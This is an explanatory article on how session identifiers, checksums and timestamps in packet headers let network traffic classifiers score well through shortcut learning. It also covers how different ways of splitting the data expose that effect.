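# Shortcut learning from identifiers: why session fields, checksums and timestamps inflate classifier accuracy

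## Packets, flows and how traffic classifiers are tested

Shortcut learning from identifiers is a machine-learning fault in which a classifier, a program that sorts examples into classes, scores well in testing because it recognises where an example came from, though it has learned little about the class itself. Researchers have studied the fault most closely in network traffic. In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model named ET-BERT could match packets to 120 websites. It chose the right website for 97.4% of test packets when packets from the same connection could appear in both the training and the test data. When the researchers kept the test connections out of training entirely, accuracy was 28.0%. The two training sets also differed in other ways, so this change may not explain the whole drop. Still, the lower figure is closer to what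 a network operator would get, because live traffic consists of connections that no training set contains.

### Packets, headers and flows

Computers on the internet exchange data in packets, short blocks of bytes that travel separately. A packet starts with headers, which hold the information needed to deliver it, and ends with a payload, the piece of a web page, call or file that the application is sending.

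A packet's headers come in layers. The Ethernet header holds the hardware (MAC) addresses of two devices on the local network. The IP (Internet Protocol) header comes next and is normally 20 bytes long. It holds the source and destination addresses, the packet's length, an identification number, a limit on how many routers the packet may pass through (the "time to live") and a checksum, a short sum used to detect corrupted bytes. Most web traffic then has a TCP (Transmission Control Protocol) header, which is another 20 bytes before any optional fields. Its two port numbers identify the program on each machine, and its sequence and acknowledgement numbers keep the bytes in order and confirm their arrival. It also holds flags, a window size that limits how much data may be in transit, and often a pair of timestamps. Some applications instead use UDP, a simpler protocol with an 8-byte header.

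A flow is all the packets sent in either direction during one conversation between two endpoints. Software recovers flows from a recording by grouping packets that share five values: source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol. It matches replies by swapping source and destination. Usage varies between papers. *SoK* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, uses "flow" for one direction only and calls the two-way exchange a session.

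Encryption hides the payload but leaves the IP and TCP headers readable, because routers and the receiving machine need them. *netFound* (Beltiukov, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 95% of web traffic uses TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. The current version, TLS 1.3, also hides part of the handshake in which the two machines set up the encryption. The server name indication (SNI), a field in the client's first TLS message that contains the site's name, often remains visible, though a newer mechanism called Encrypted Client Hello hides it too.

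Several teams, including ET-BERT's, have argued that ciphers are imperfectly random and leave patterns in the encrypted bytes that a model can use. Wickramasinghe and colleagues blanked everything except the encrypted payload and retrained two models on ten classes, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. ET-BERT reached between 9% and 14%, depending on the dataset and on how they divided the traffic. The other model, YaTC, reached 22% to 38%, but it did better in every setting, at 33% to 50%, when they overwrote the encrypted bytes with a constant value so that only the payload's length remained. The useful information was therefore the length, and anything else that distinguishes encrypted flows has to come from the headers, the timing or the few parts of the handshake still in plain text.

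### What the classifiers learn from

Network operators classify traffic to prioritize calls over downloads, plan capacity, bill customers and detect intrusions. Rezaei and Liu (2018), in *Deep Learning for Encrypted Traffic Classification*, describe how the methods changed. Early classifiers used the port number, which worked until applications began to use non-standard ports or well-known ports associated with other applications. Later classifiers searched payloads for characteristic strings, which encryption made mostly impossible. Next came machine learning on the statistics of each flow, and then deep learning on raw bytes. Current work mostly concerns three tasks listed in *Bias in the Shadows* (2026): classifying traffic that passes through a VPN (a virtual private network, an encrypted tunnel through an intermediate server), distinguishing malware from benign traffic, and identifying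 the application behind an encrypted flow.

For each task, a model needs examples labeled with the right answers. Researchers usually run one application on a controlled machine, record all the traffic, and label every packet with that application's name. These labels are imperfect because the recording can include background traffic. Rezaei and Liu cite a finding that 70% of smartphone traffic is background activity that the user did not directly cause. Other datasets take the label from the SNI.

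A model's features are the measurements it uses to predict the label. They may be header fields, payload bytes, summaries of a whole flow such as its average packet length, or the sizes, directions and spacing in time of successive packets. In older systems, an expert chose each feature. A deep-learning model usually receives all or nearly all of a packet's bytes and learns during training which ones to use.

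Those bytes can include both identifiers and behavioural features. An identifier is any value that helps to tell which flow, machine or recording an example came from. Behavioural features, such as packet sizes, directions and gaps, describe what the connection is doing. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (Sharma, Saini and Behl, 2026) builds this distinction into its data format. It keeps addresses, destination ports, server names, timestamps and recording numbers as "provenance", which can be used to organise the test, and gives the model only "behaviour". The distinction is not always clear. Rezaei and Liu point out that an address belonging to Google narrows the choice to Google's applications, but they urge caution because many unrelated sites share the servers of content delivery networks and because networks reassign addresses.

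### The datasets and the models

Four public datasets recur in this literature, and *Traffic-CBM* (2026), a recent classifier paper, still relies on all of them.

| Dataset | Recorded traffic | Usual tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ISCX-VPN | Chat, mail, calls, video and file transfer, with and without a VPN | VPN or not; 6 services; 16 or 17 applications |
| USTC-TFC | 10 ordinary applications and 10 kinds of malware | Malware or not; 20 applications |
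| CSTNET-TLS1.3 | Visits to sites that use TLS 1.3, from March to July 2021 | Which of 120 websites |
| CipherSpectrum | 120,000 flows, spread equally over three TLS 1.3 ciphers | Which of 40 domains |

The two oldest, ISCX-VPN and USTC-TFC, both date from 2016 and are a poor match for the task researchers use them for. Wickramasinghe and colleagues searched them for protocols such as TLS and QUIC, and classed 98.9% of the ISCX-VPN sessions and 94.7% of the USTC-TFC sessions as unencrypted. They built CipherSpectrum in response. High scores on the two older datasets may be partly due to readable payloads. Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2022) introduced CSTNET-TLS1.3 in *ET-BERT* and labelled it by SNI, but the public files omit the opening handshake, so the SNI is missing.

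Most of the models examined here are what *Talk Like a Packet* (2026) calls traffic foundation models, which learn in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to fill in hidden bytes in a large quantity of unlabelled traffic. Lin and colleagues used about 30 GB. In fine-tuning, it trains on a smaller labelled set for a particular task. The pre-trained part, the encoder, turns a packet or flow into a list of numbers, and a small classifier turns those numbers into a class. Researchers can freeze the encoder and train only the classifier, or they can fine-tune every weight, as was done for both ET-BERT figures above.

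ET-BERT adapts BERT, a language model, and treats pairs of bytes as words. It classifies either a single packet or five consecutive ones. Its developers, Lin and colleagues, removed the Ethernet header, the IP header and the TCP ports because such fields identify connections too strongly, but they kept the rest of the TCP header, including sequence numbers. *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025) describes ET-BERT as reading only encrypted payload, which does not match their account.

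YaTC borrows from image recognition instead. In *Yet Another Traffic Classifier* (2023), Zhao, Zhan and colleagues set a flow's ports to zero, randomise its addresses, and arrange its first five packets as a grid of 40 by 40 bytes, with 80 header bytes and 240 payload bytes per packet. *NetMamba* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) also uses header and payload bytes from the first packets of a flow, but replaces the transformer, whose computation grows with the square of the input's length, with Mamba, whose computation grows in proportion to it. netFound differs most from the others. Beltiukov and colleagues give it header fields one by one, along with timing, direction and statistics on bursts of packets, but no payloads or IP addresses.

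Researchers often compare these models with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree is a chain of simple tests on features, such as whether the time to live exceeds some number. A random forest needs no pre-training and trains in seconds, and researchers can measure how much it relied on each feature.

### Scores

Researchers train a model on one part of the data, the training set, and test it on another, the test set. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the model gets right. It can be misleading when some classes are much larger than others. If 90 of 100 test packets come from a video site and 10 from a mail site, a classifier that always answers "video" is 90% accurate but gets every mail packet wrong.

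Macro-F1 exposes this. For each class, precision P is the share of the model's answers naming that class that are correct, and recall R is the share of the class's examples that the model finds. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over all classes, so a class of ten packets counts as much as a class of ninety. In the example, video has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of about 0.95. Mail has an F1 of 0, so macro-F1 is about 0.47. Macro-F1 was also lower than accuracy when Zhao and colleagues tested netFound with its encoder frozen. It told VPN traffic from other traffic with 76.0% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 61.9%.

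### Three ways to split the data

Either score is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers divided the data. Suppose a laptop visits the same website twice. The first visit produces flow A, with packets A1, A2 and A3, and the second produces flow B, with packets B1, B2 and B3. The data also includes flows from other websites, which the drawing leaves out.

| Split | Training set | Test set |
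|---|---|---|
| Per-packet | A1, A3, B2, B3 | A2, B1 |
| Per-flow | A1, A2, A3 | B1, B2, B3 |
| Host-disjoint | A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 | Flows that a different machine started |

A per-packet split assigns packets to the training and test sets at random. The model can then be tested on packet A2 after training on A1 and A3, which are labelled with the website, so anything that links the three packets reveals the answer. Zhao and colleagues found this split in all the earlier work they examined that classified single packets, and *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) reports that many studies still use it.

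A per-flow split keeps all packets of a flow on the same side. The model may still classify one packet at a time. *NetCoFi* (2026), for example, trains on single packets but splits the data into training, validation and test sets by flow. To classify B1 correctly, the model now has to use something it learned from the first visit that also applies to the second.

A per-flow split can still share identifiers between the training and test sets, because addresses recur across flows. Zhao and colleagues trained a random forest on header fields for the 120-website task, using a per-flow split. Its macro-F1 was 78.0%, and fell to 39.4% when they removed the IP addresses.

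A stricter, host-disjoint split keeps all flows that one machine started together in either the training set or the test set. *Shortcut in Generalization* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this split "initiator-disjoint" and compares it with a random assignment of whole flows. Switching from the random split to the host-disjoint one lowered YaTC's macro-F1 from 78.3% to 23.2% on ISCX-VPN and from 99.1% to 75.2% on USTC-TFC. NetMamba's macro-F1 fell by about as much on each dataset.

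Flows can also share a recording, a date or a server, and Sharma and colleagues tested grouping by each. On a collection of 5G recordings, each of a single application, their model scored a macro-F1 of 0.992 when they assigned flows at random and 0.567 when they kept each recording on one side of the split. On a month of traffic from a national research network, the score was about 0.78 with random assignment and stayed there when they split by day, date order or client machine. Only holding out servers lowered it, to 0.588. The grouping that matters therefore depends on how the data was produced, and a split that controls for one shared property may leave others uncontrolled.

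A stricter split can also make the task harder for reasons unrelated to identifiers. Several applications in the 5G collection have only one or two recordings. In one of the splits by recording, the model had to recognise "metaverse" traffic from Roblox after training on a different application, Zepeto. This may explain some of the drop to 0.567.

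## What each header field gives away

Header fields differ in what they identify. A client's port number stays the same throughout one flow and usually changes for the next, so it identifies the flow. An IP address carries over from one flow to another, so it identifies a machine. Other fields depend on the network path or on when the packet was sent. A per-flow split deals only with fields that identify a flow. A machine's address, or timestamps from its clock, can still appear in both the training and test sets.

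Zhao and colleagues call addresses and ports explicit flow IDs because they define the flow. They call sequence numbers and TCP timestamps implicit flow IDs because these fields, though they have other purposes, still show which packets belong together. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, uses a broader term, "transient numeric identifiers", for values such as temporary port numbers, initial sequence numbers and IP identification numbers.

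Many of these numbers are hard to predict by design. Gont traces attacks that exploited them back more than 30 years, and several standards now recommend randomness as a defence. A classifier can still memorise a random number if a machine picks it once and keeps it for a whole connection. The number is then a good label for that connection, even though it contains no information about the application.

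### Addresses and ports

A port number has 16 bits. A server listens on a fixed port, such as 443 for encrypted web pages, so its port mostly identifies a type of service. The client's operating system picks a temporary, or ephemeral, port for each new connection. The client's port is the source port in a request and the destination port in the reply, so a model needs the packet's direction to identify which port is temporary.

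The client's 16-bit port stays the same until the connection ends. A randomly chosen port identifies only the flow. Ports assigned in order also roughly indicate when each flow began, because flows that start close together get neighbouring numbers. Systems reuse ports, so two unrelated flows in a large dataset will often have the same one.

Addresses last longer, since a server may keep its IP address for months and a test laptop may keep one for an entire recording campaign. Many home and office networks use network address translation (NAT), which replaces the addresses of several machines with one shared address. In a recording made outside such a network, the IP address identifies the network but not the individual machine. The MAC addresses in the Ethernet header are used only to get a packet to the next device. On a laptop's recording, a packet from a website has the MAC address of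 the local router, so this field identifies the recording setup and contains no information about the website.

### Sequence and acknowledgement numbers

TCP numbers every byte of data, with a separate count for each direction of a flow. A packet's 32-bit sequence number gives the position of its first data byte, and its acknowledgement number gives the next byte the sender expects from the other machine.

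The counts do not start at zero. Under an older rule, a machine took each starting value from a single clock that advanced about every 4 microseconds. An attacker could open one connection, read the clock and predict the starting value of the next. Gont and Bellovin (2012), in *Defending against Sequence Number Attacks*, specified a formula to prevent this, and the current TCP standard includes it:

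$$\text{ISN} = M + F(\text{local address}, \text{local port}, \text{remote address}, \text{remote port}, \text{secret key})$$

ISN is the initial sequence number and M is the 4-microsecond clock. F is a pseudorandom function, whose output nobody can predict without the secret key. Google's Fuchsia operating system implements the formula with a random 16-byte secret.

The research papers describe the starting value as random, which is a slight simplification. A new client port changes the output of F, so two visits to the same website normally start at unrelated numbers. If a client reuses a port to reach the same server port, F returns the same value and only the clock differs. The new count starts 250,000 higher for every second that has passed, until the clock wraps after just under five hours.

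The following invented exchange shows what stays constant within a flow. The numbers are hexadecimal, so each digit stands for four bits. The client sends a 500-byte request, and the server answers with 20,000 bytes.

| Packet | Sequence number | Acknowledgement number |
|---|---|---|
| Client's request | 5A3C 1001 | 91E0 7001 |
| Server's first data packet | 91E0 7001 | 5A3C 11F5 |
| Client's last acknowledgement | 5A3C 11F5 | 91E0 BE21 |

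The last four digits of each number change as data arrives, but the first four, 5A3C and 91E0, are the same in all three packets. The first four change only when a count passes a multiple of 65,536, which happens rarely in a short exchange. A one-gigabyte download moves the server's count through almost a quarter of its range. The client sends very little data during such a download, so its first four digits may never change.

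Zhao and colleagues describe the pair of numbers as placing each flow in a random space of about 64 bits. The leading half of each number would usually be enough to tell flows apart. Among 10,000 flows with evenly spread starting values, about 760 of the roughly 50 million possible pairs of flows would share the leading half of the client's number, but the chance that at least one pair shares the leading halves of both numbers is about 1%. ET-BERT's input excludes addresses and ports but still includes both numbers.

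TCP sequence and acknowledgement numbers also carry information about behaviour. The distance from the starting value is the number of bytes sent so far, and researchers can keep that distance while discarding the starting value. They have to do this for both fields, because one machine's acknowledgement number repeats the other machine's sequence number.

### The IP identification number

A router can cut an oversized packet into fragments, and the receiver uses a 16-bit identification number, the IP ID, to reassemble them. According to Wickramasinghe and colleagues, the sender draws a pseudorandom starting value for each session and then adds one for every packet. The IP ID would then resemble a short sequence number whose leading byte changes only once every 256 packets. That byte would stay constant within most short flows, so a classifier could use it to recognize them.

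The standard allows far more variety. Touch (2013), in *Updated Specification of the IPv4 ID Field*, requires distinct values only for packets that are already fragments or that routers may still fragment. Senders may use any value in all other packets, which Touch calls "atomic", and every device that reads the header must ignore that value. The earlier rule required all packets of one protocol between two addresses to have different values for as long as a packet might survive in the network, usually taken as two minutes. With 1,500-byte packets, that would have limited the traffic to 6.4 megabits per second. Fast machines were already breaking the rule, and some mobile phones had sent the same value in every packet for years.

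The IP ID identifies different things depending on how the sender sets it. If the machine keeps one counter for each connection, the field labels a flow, as Wickramasinghe and colleagues describe. If it keeps a single counter for all its flows, nearby values indicate packets sent by the same machine at about the same time. At 1,000 packets per second, that counter would return to its starting point after about 66 seconds. A new random number for every packet would identify nothing. A constant number cannot separate flows, but it may reveal the type of device.

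Researchers have to inspect a dataset to find out which case applies, and a single dataset may contain several. In IPv6, the newer version of the protocol, the field appears only in an optional header that most packets lack.

### TCP timestamps and capture time

The TCP timestamp option adds two 32-bit numbers to a packet, which *TCP Extensions for High Performance* (Borman et al., 2014) calls TSval and TSecr. TSval is the current reading of the sender's timestamp clock, and TSecr repeats a recent TSval from the other machine. When a machine gets its own reading back, it can subtract that from the current reading to measure the round-trip time. Receivers also use timestamps to reject old duplicate packets. If both machines agree during the opening handshake to use the option, every later packet must include it, except some that abort the connection.

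The clock that sets TSval, the TCP timestamp value, must advance steadily but need not show the time of day. Borman et al. chose a range of 1 millisecond to 1 second per tick. The upper 16 bits of TSval stay constant for up to 66 seconds at the fastest rate and up to 18 hours at the slowest. Packets from the same flow therefore have similar values, so Zhao and colleagues class the timestamps as an implicit flow ID.

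The field can also link flows, depending on where the clock starts. A simple implementation counts from when the machine booted, so all of the machine's flows share one clock. At 1 millisecond per tick, a flow that opens 30 seconds after another starts 30,000 higher, and a model can learn which range of values belongs to which recording. Borman et al. recommend adding a random offset for each connection, because a plain uptime clock reveals information to attackers. The offset removes the link between flows, but the timestamps within each flow remain as close together as before.

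Westphal changed the Linux kernel to add a separate offset to each connection's TCP timestamps, because plain timestamps had made it easy to count the devices behind a shared address and to track individual ones. The offset comes from the generator that also produces initial sequence numbers. Without such offsets, flows from one machine can share a clock across the training and test sets, even when the data is split by flow. Whether this happens depends on the age and configuration of the recorded machines. The server has its own timestamp clock, and a recording can contain both machines that use offsets and machines that don't.

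Subtracting one timestamp from another does not always remove the identifier. *Bias in the Shadows* mentions subtracting TSecr from TSval to avoid absolute values. Those values come from different machines' clocks, so the result includes the difference between the clocks' starting points. That difference stays constant throughout the flow, and delays or pauses add only a small amount to it. Subtracting the same sender's previous TSval does remove the identifier, because it leaves only the time between the two packets.

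Some machines do not use the TCP timestamp option, and some network equipment strips it out. Its presence therefore provides information about the machine or the network path even after researchers blank both of its timestamp values. Borman et al. add that the combination, order and padding of TCP options can help to fingerprint a system.

Capture time is the date and time a packet arrived, according to the recording machine's clock. The recording software stores it beside the packet in the file, not in the packet itself. Analysts need these times to calculate the gaps between packets, which are behavioural features, but the absolute time identifies when a packet was captured and, usually, which recording it came from. It does not depend on TCP, and no random offset hides it. A model that reads only packet bytes never receives it, but a table of flow statistics may include it as the flow's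 start time. A rule based on past dates is useless on live traffic, because every new packet arrives after the training data ended.

### Checksums

A checksum can leak the other bytes in a header because it is calculated from them. To calculate an IP header's checksum, the sender splits the header into 16-bit words and adds them, leaving out the checksum itself. If the total needs more than 16 bits, the sender removes the extra leading bits and adds them to the rest, a step known as folding. The sender then inverts every bit of the result and stores it. Each router changes the time to live, so it repeats part of this calculation.

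Consider this 20-byte header:

| Words (hexadecimal) | Contents |
|---|---|
| 4500 | Version, header length and type of service |
| 0073 | Total length, 115 bytes |
| 0000 | IP ID |
| 4000 | A flag that forbids fragmentation |
| 4011 | Time to live of 64; protocol 17, which is UDP |
| B861 | Checksum |
| C0A8 0001 | Source address, 192.168.0.1 |
| C0A8 00C7 | Destination address, 192.168.0.199 |

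The first five words add up to C584. The four address words add up to 18218, which folds to 8219. The two sums add up to 1479D, which folds to 479E. Inverting the bits gives the checksum, B861.

Now suppose a researcher sets both addresses to zero and leaves the rest alone. Anyone can invert B861 to get back to 479E and then subtract C584. In this kind of arithmetic, subtracting a number means adding its inverted form, which here is 3A7B:

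$$\text{479E} + \text{3A7B} = \text{8219}$$

This is the folded sum of the addresses that the researcher removed. It holds only part of their information, because two addresses have 64 bits and the sum has 16. About 280 trillion pairs of addresses would produce any given sum, but a dataset contains far fewer pairs. If one laptop visits 120 servers with evenly spread addresses, there is about a 90% chance that all 120 sums differ. The sum is also the same in both directions, because swapping source and destination does not change it.

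If one address is known to be 192.168.0.1, subtracting its words from 8219 leaves C16F, the folded sum of the other address's two halves. If the first half is known to be C0A8 (192.168), as on many local networks, the second half is 00C7, and the full address is 192.168.0.199.

A model can sometimes memorise checksums instead of learning this calculation. When the IP ID and the other header words stay constant, packets of equal length travelling in one direction between two machines all have the same checksum. Small changes to the header also tend to produce small changes in the checksum. Raising the IP ID in the example from 0000 to 0001 lowers the checksum from B861 to B860. Wickramasinghe and colleagues note that neighbouring packets have similar checksums and attribute this to the packet length and the IP ID. But the addresses also contribute, and their contribution can carry over from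 one flow to the next.

Replacing the addresses with random ones has the same weakness unless the researcher also recalculates or removes the checksum. Among the cleaning methods Zhao and colleagues list, the one for the PTU model removes both checksums and addresses, and the one for ET-BERT discards the whole IP header. For YaTC and NetMamba, they mention changes only to addresses and ports.

The TCP checksum covers the TCP header, the data and a few values from the IP header, including both addresses. For an acknowledgement without data, subtracting the visible fields from the checksum recovers the folded sum of the addresses, or of the addresses and ports if the researcher has blanked both. A model that receives only the first few hundred bytes of a packet with a long encrypted payload cannot do this, because the missing bytes make the checksum look random. IPv6 has no header checksum,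 but its TCP checksum still covers the addresses. Checksums can also reveal how a recording was made, since a capture on the sending machine may record them before the network card has filled them in.

### Time to live and window size

The sender sets a packet's time to live (TTL) to a starting value, often 64 or 128 depending on the operating system. Each router subtracts one and discards the packet if the value reaches zero. The recorded value therefore depends on the starting value as well as the number of routers crossed, although *Bias in the Shadows* describes it as reflecting the number of routers. A value of 57 probably means that the packet started at 64 and crossed seven routers.

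The TTL therefore depends on both the sending system and the packet's path. In traffic recorded on a laptop, outgoing packets show only the starting value, while the values on incoming packets also depend on the distance to the server. The field takes few values in practice, so it cannot identify each of thousands of flows. It can still separate two machines or two groups of servers, and it stays the same across flows until the route changes.

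The window size is the amount of data a machine is currently prepared to receive. Connections often use a scaling factor that the machines exchange only in the opening handshake, so the same number can represent different amounts in different flows. The header does not contain TCP's separate limit for congestion, which only the sender tracks, although Wickramasinghe and colleagues list congestion among the influences on the window field. Network conditions can still affect the window indirectly, for instance when a receiver enlarges its buffer for a fast connection.

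*Bias in the Shadows* measured this sensitivity by recording the same applications on two networks. One was stable and ran at 100 megabits per second. The other ran at 10, lost between 2.5% and 5% of packets, and added a delay of about 200 milliseconds. The paper compared the recordings using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The divergence was 2.36 for the window size, 0.53 for the TCP flags and 0.06 for the length of the TCP data. A model that relies on the window size may therefore fail on a different network even if the applications behave as before. The window size does still reflect some application behaviour, because a program that reads its data slowly will fill the buffer and shrink the window.

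### Two ways to sort the fields

Wickramasinghe and colleagues group fields by the kind of overfitting they cause. *Data-leakage overfitting* comes from information that may be missing when the model is in use, such as addresses, ports and the server name (SNI). The server name is easy to include by accident. They estimate that a model will generally receive it if it reads more than about 700 bytes from the start of a session, or at least the first four packets. *Contextual overfitting* comes from side effects of the protocols, such as sequence numbers, the IP ID and the IP checksum, when researchers cut one session into several examples. *Temporal overfitting* comes from TCP timestamps and window size, which vary with time and network conditions.

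The categories in *Bias in the Shadows* are closer to a guide for how to treat each field. Its *data-leakage identifiers* are again addresses, ports and the server name. *Relative artefacts* are fields such as sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and TCP timestamps, whose absolute values identify a host or session but whose differences are meaningful. *Task-agnostic fields* depend on the environment or have little to do with the application, and include TTL, window size and both checksums.

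The two schemes classify addresses, ports and server names the same way but differ on most other fields. Wickramasinghe and colleagues group TCP timestamps with the window size because both change over time. *Bias in the Shadows* groups them with sequence numbers because subtracting one packet's value from another's gives the gap between them, which is useful. The second grouping is more helpful to someone preparing data, but neither separates timestamps with a random offset from those without one. A timestamp with the offset identifies a flow, much as a sequence number does, while one without it also identifies a machine and a moment, and can do so even when each flow supplies only one example.

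Neither scheme classifies the IP checksum well. Wickramasinghe and colleagues class it as contextual and *Bias in the Shadows* classes it as task-agnostic, but it can reveal part of the IP addresses, and both schemes class addresses as leakage. A checksum is best classified by the fields it covers, and researchers who remove one of those fields also need to deal with the checksum.

The table below compares the two schemes with what each field can identify. A dash means that the scheme does not list the field.

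| Field | What it can identify | How long it stays informative | Wickramasinghe and colleagues | *Bias in the Shadows* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC addresses | Local machine or router | While the equipment stays in place | Data leakage | – |
| IP addresses | Machine or shared network | Across flows, until reassignment | Data leakage | Leakage identifier |
| Server port | Type of service | Across flows | Data leakage | Leakage identifier |
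| Client port | Flow | The whole flow | Data leakage | Leakage identifier |
| Sequence and acknowledgement numbers | Flow | Leading half: until the count passes a multiple of 65,536 | Contextual | Relative artefact |
| IP ID | Flow, machine and moment, device type or nothing | Depends on the sender; leading byte of a per-connection counter: up to 256 packets | Contextual | – |
| IP checksum | Pair of addresses | Across flows, while the addresses last | Contextual | Task-agnostic |
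| TCP checksum | Addresses and ports, if the model sees all the data | While those values last | – | Task-agnostic |
| TCP timestamps | Flow; without a random offset, also machine and moment | Leading half: 66 seconds to 18 hours; an uptime clock: until reboot or wrap-around | Temporal | Relative artefact |
| Capture time | Moment and recording | Permanently, within the dataset | – | – |
| TTL | Operating system and path | Across flows, until the route changes | – | Task-agnostic |
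| Window size | Receiving system and network conditions | Can change within a flow | Temporal | Task-agnostic |

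## Shortcut, leakage and memorisation: why a memorised identifier raises the score

### A classifier that sees only session numbers

Suppose a dataset has 10 classes, with 100 flows per class and 50 packets per flow, which makes 1,000 flows and 50,000 packets. Each flow has a random 32-bit session number that appears in all of its packets. The classifier is a lookup table whose only input is this number. In training, it stores each session number with the class of its flow. In testing, it returns the stored class, or guesses if the number is new.

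A random 80/20 per-packet split puts about 40 of each flow's packets into the training set and about 10 into the test set. The chance that a given flow has no training packets is 0.2 to the power of 50, or about 1 in 10<sup>35</sup>. The table therefore has an entry for practically every test packet and scores close to 100%. Two flows could draw the same number, but the chance of this happening among 1,000 flows is about 1 in 8,600.

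A per-flow split puts 200 whole flows into the test set. The table contains none of their numbers, so every prediction is a guess and accuracy is 10%.

If we instead give each flow one of the ten labels at random, with the same label for all of its packets, the table still scores close to 100% under the per-packet split, because it only has to look up the label stored for each flow. These labels are unrelated to the true classes, so the score measures only how well the table identifies flows and isn't evidence that the classifier has learned about the classes.

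In a similar experiment on real traffic, Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on the source port alone. Its macro-F1 on ISCX-VPN was 43.1 points higher under a per-packet split than under a per-flow split.

### How the score depends on shared identifiers

The inflation depends on the share of test examples whose identifier also appears in the training set. If that share is *s*, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = s \times A_{\text{seen}} + (1 - s) \times A_{\text{new}}$$

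where A<sub>seen</sub> is the accuracy on test examples with a familiar identifier and A<sub>new</sub> is the accuracy on the rest. This is a weighted average, so it holds for any classifier. A model that gets 99% of familiar examples and 40% of new ones right will score 99% if every test identifier is familiar, 69.5% if half are, and 40% if none are.

In the thought experiment, A<sub>seen</sub> is 100% and A<sub>new</sub> is 10%. If each flow has *k* packets, a test packet has *k* − 1 companions, and each of them has an 80% chance of being in the training set. The shared fraction is therefore 1 − 0.2<sup>*k*−1</sup>, which rises very quickly:

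| Packets per flow | Test packets from a familiar flow | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 80% | 82% |
| 3 | 96% | 96.4% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Yu and colleagues saw the same pattern in real data. The gap between scores on per-packet and per-flow splits was near zero when they kept one packet per flow and grew as they kept more.

They also varied the share of source addresses that appeared on both sides of the split. Going from no overlap to complete overlap raised accuracy by 33.3 points for a simple linear classifier and 32.1 points for ET-BERT. When they masked the MAC addresses, frame numbers, IP addresses and ports and retrained, the gain was only about 8 points. The remaining gain may come from other identifiers, or from real regularities in each machine's traffic.

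The formula also helps to predict accuracy in use, if the value of *s* is the one for live traffic. For a client port or an initial sequence number, *s* should be close to zero, because a match with an old flow would be a coincidence. For server addresses, *s* can be much higher. If 70% of a network's traffic goes to servers that were in the training data, the model with accuracies of 99% and 40% would get about 81% right. A test with no familiar servers would then underestimate its accuracy.

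Real sequence numbers change from packet to packet, so a table of exact values would often fail to match new packets. A model can instead learn the range of values each flow uses. If 1,000 flows each send 100 kB in one direction, their ranges cover at most 100 million of the 4.29 billion possible values, or about 2.3%. A packet therefore has about a 2.3% chance of falling within another flow's range, and when it does, its acknowledgement number would usually identify the correct flow. For the same reason, about 98% of packets from new flows fall in the gaps between known ranges, where the model's answer is arbitrary.

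### Terms that overlap but differ

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, classify decision rules by the tests they pass. An *overfitting* rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples from the same distribution. A *shortcut* works on both but fails on data that differ systematically from the training set. The intended rule works on all three. In their demonstration, a network learned to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape.

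By this classification, the lookup table is a shortcut under the per-packet split and an overfitting rule under the per-flow split. The table works the same way in both cases, but the per-packet test does not expose the overfitting.

*Leakage* concerns the information available to a model, whether or not the model uses it. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines it as the introduction of information about the target that should not legitimately be available. Its proposed remedy includes a "learn-predict separation", which keeps the data used for learning apart from the data to be predicted.

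A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and the label that does not come from what defines the class. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, formalise this by splitting each example into a core feature and a spurious feature. The label depends only on the core feature, so the spurious feature adds no information about the label once the core feature is known. In a photograph of a boat, the boat is the core feature and the blue background is the spurious one.

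One source of such correlations is *confounding*, in which a third factor affects both the feature and the label. If a laboratory records mail on Monday and video on Tuesday, the recording schedule determines both the capture time and the class.

*Memorisation* has a formal definition from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* Train a model on a dataset *S*, then train it again without example *i*. The memorisation score is the difference in the probability of labelling that example correctly:

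$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained on } S] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained on } S \text{ without } i]$$

Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised if its memorisation score exceeds a fixed value, such as 0.5. The expected average score equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy.

This measure can miss the memorisation of flows. Under the per-packet split, removing one packet from the lookup table's training data makes no difference, because about 39 other packets have the same session number. Every packet's memorisation score is therefore zero, and the researcher sees no gap between training and test accuracy. Removing the whole flow would lower accuracy on its packets from 100% to 10%, which gives a score of 0.9.

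A shortcut does not require leakage. Suppose a classifier distinguishes mail from video by the time-to-live value in the servers' replies. This field will also be available in deployment, so using it is not leakage, but the rule may fail when a route changes. Leakage can also occur without a shortcut, for example if a dataset includes capture times but the model ignores them.

Memorisation can be harmless too. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained regression models to predict a noisy target from one meaningful feature and many random features that were unique to each example. When the random features were very small, the model learned the true curve, used the random features only to fit the noise in the training targets, and still predicted new examples accurately. When the random features were ten times larger, the model relied on them more and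 learned the curve only partially. A traffic classifier could similarly learn most classes from packet sizes and memorise the session numbers of a few mislabelled flows. New flows would not have those numbers, so the memorised exceptions would rarely affect how they were classified.

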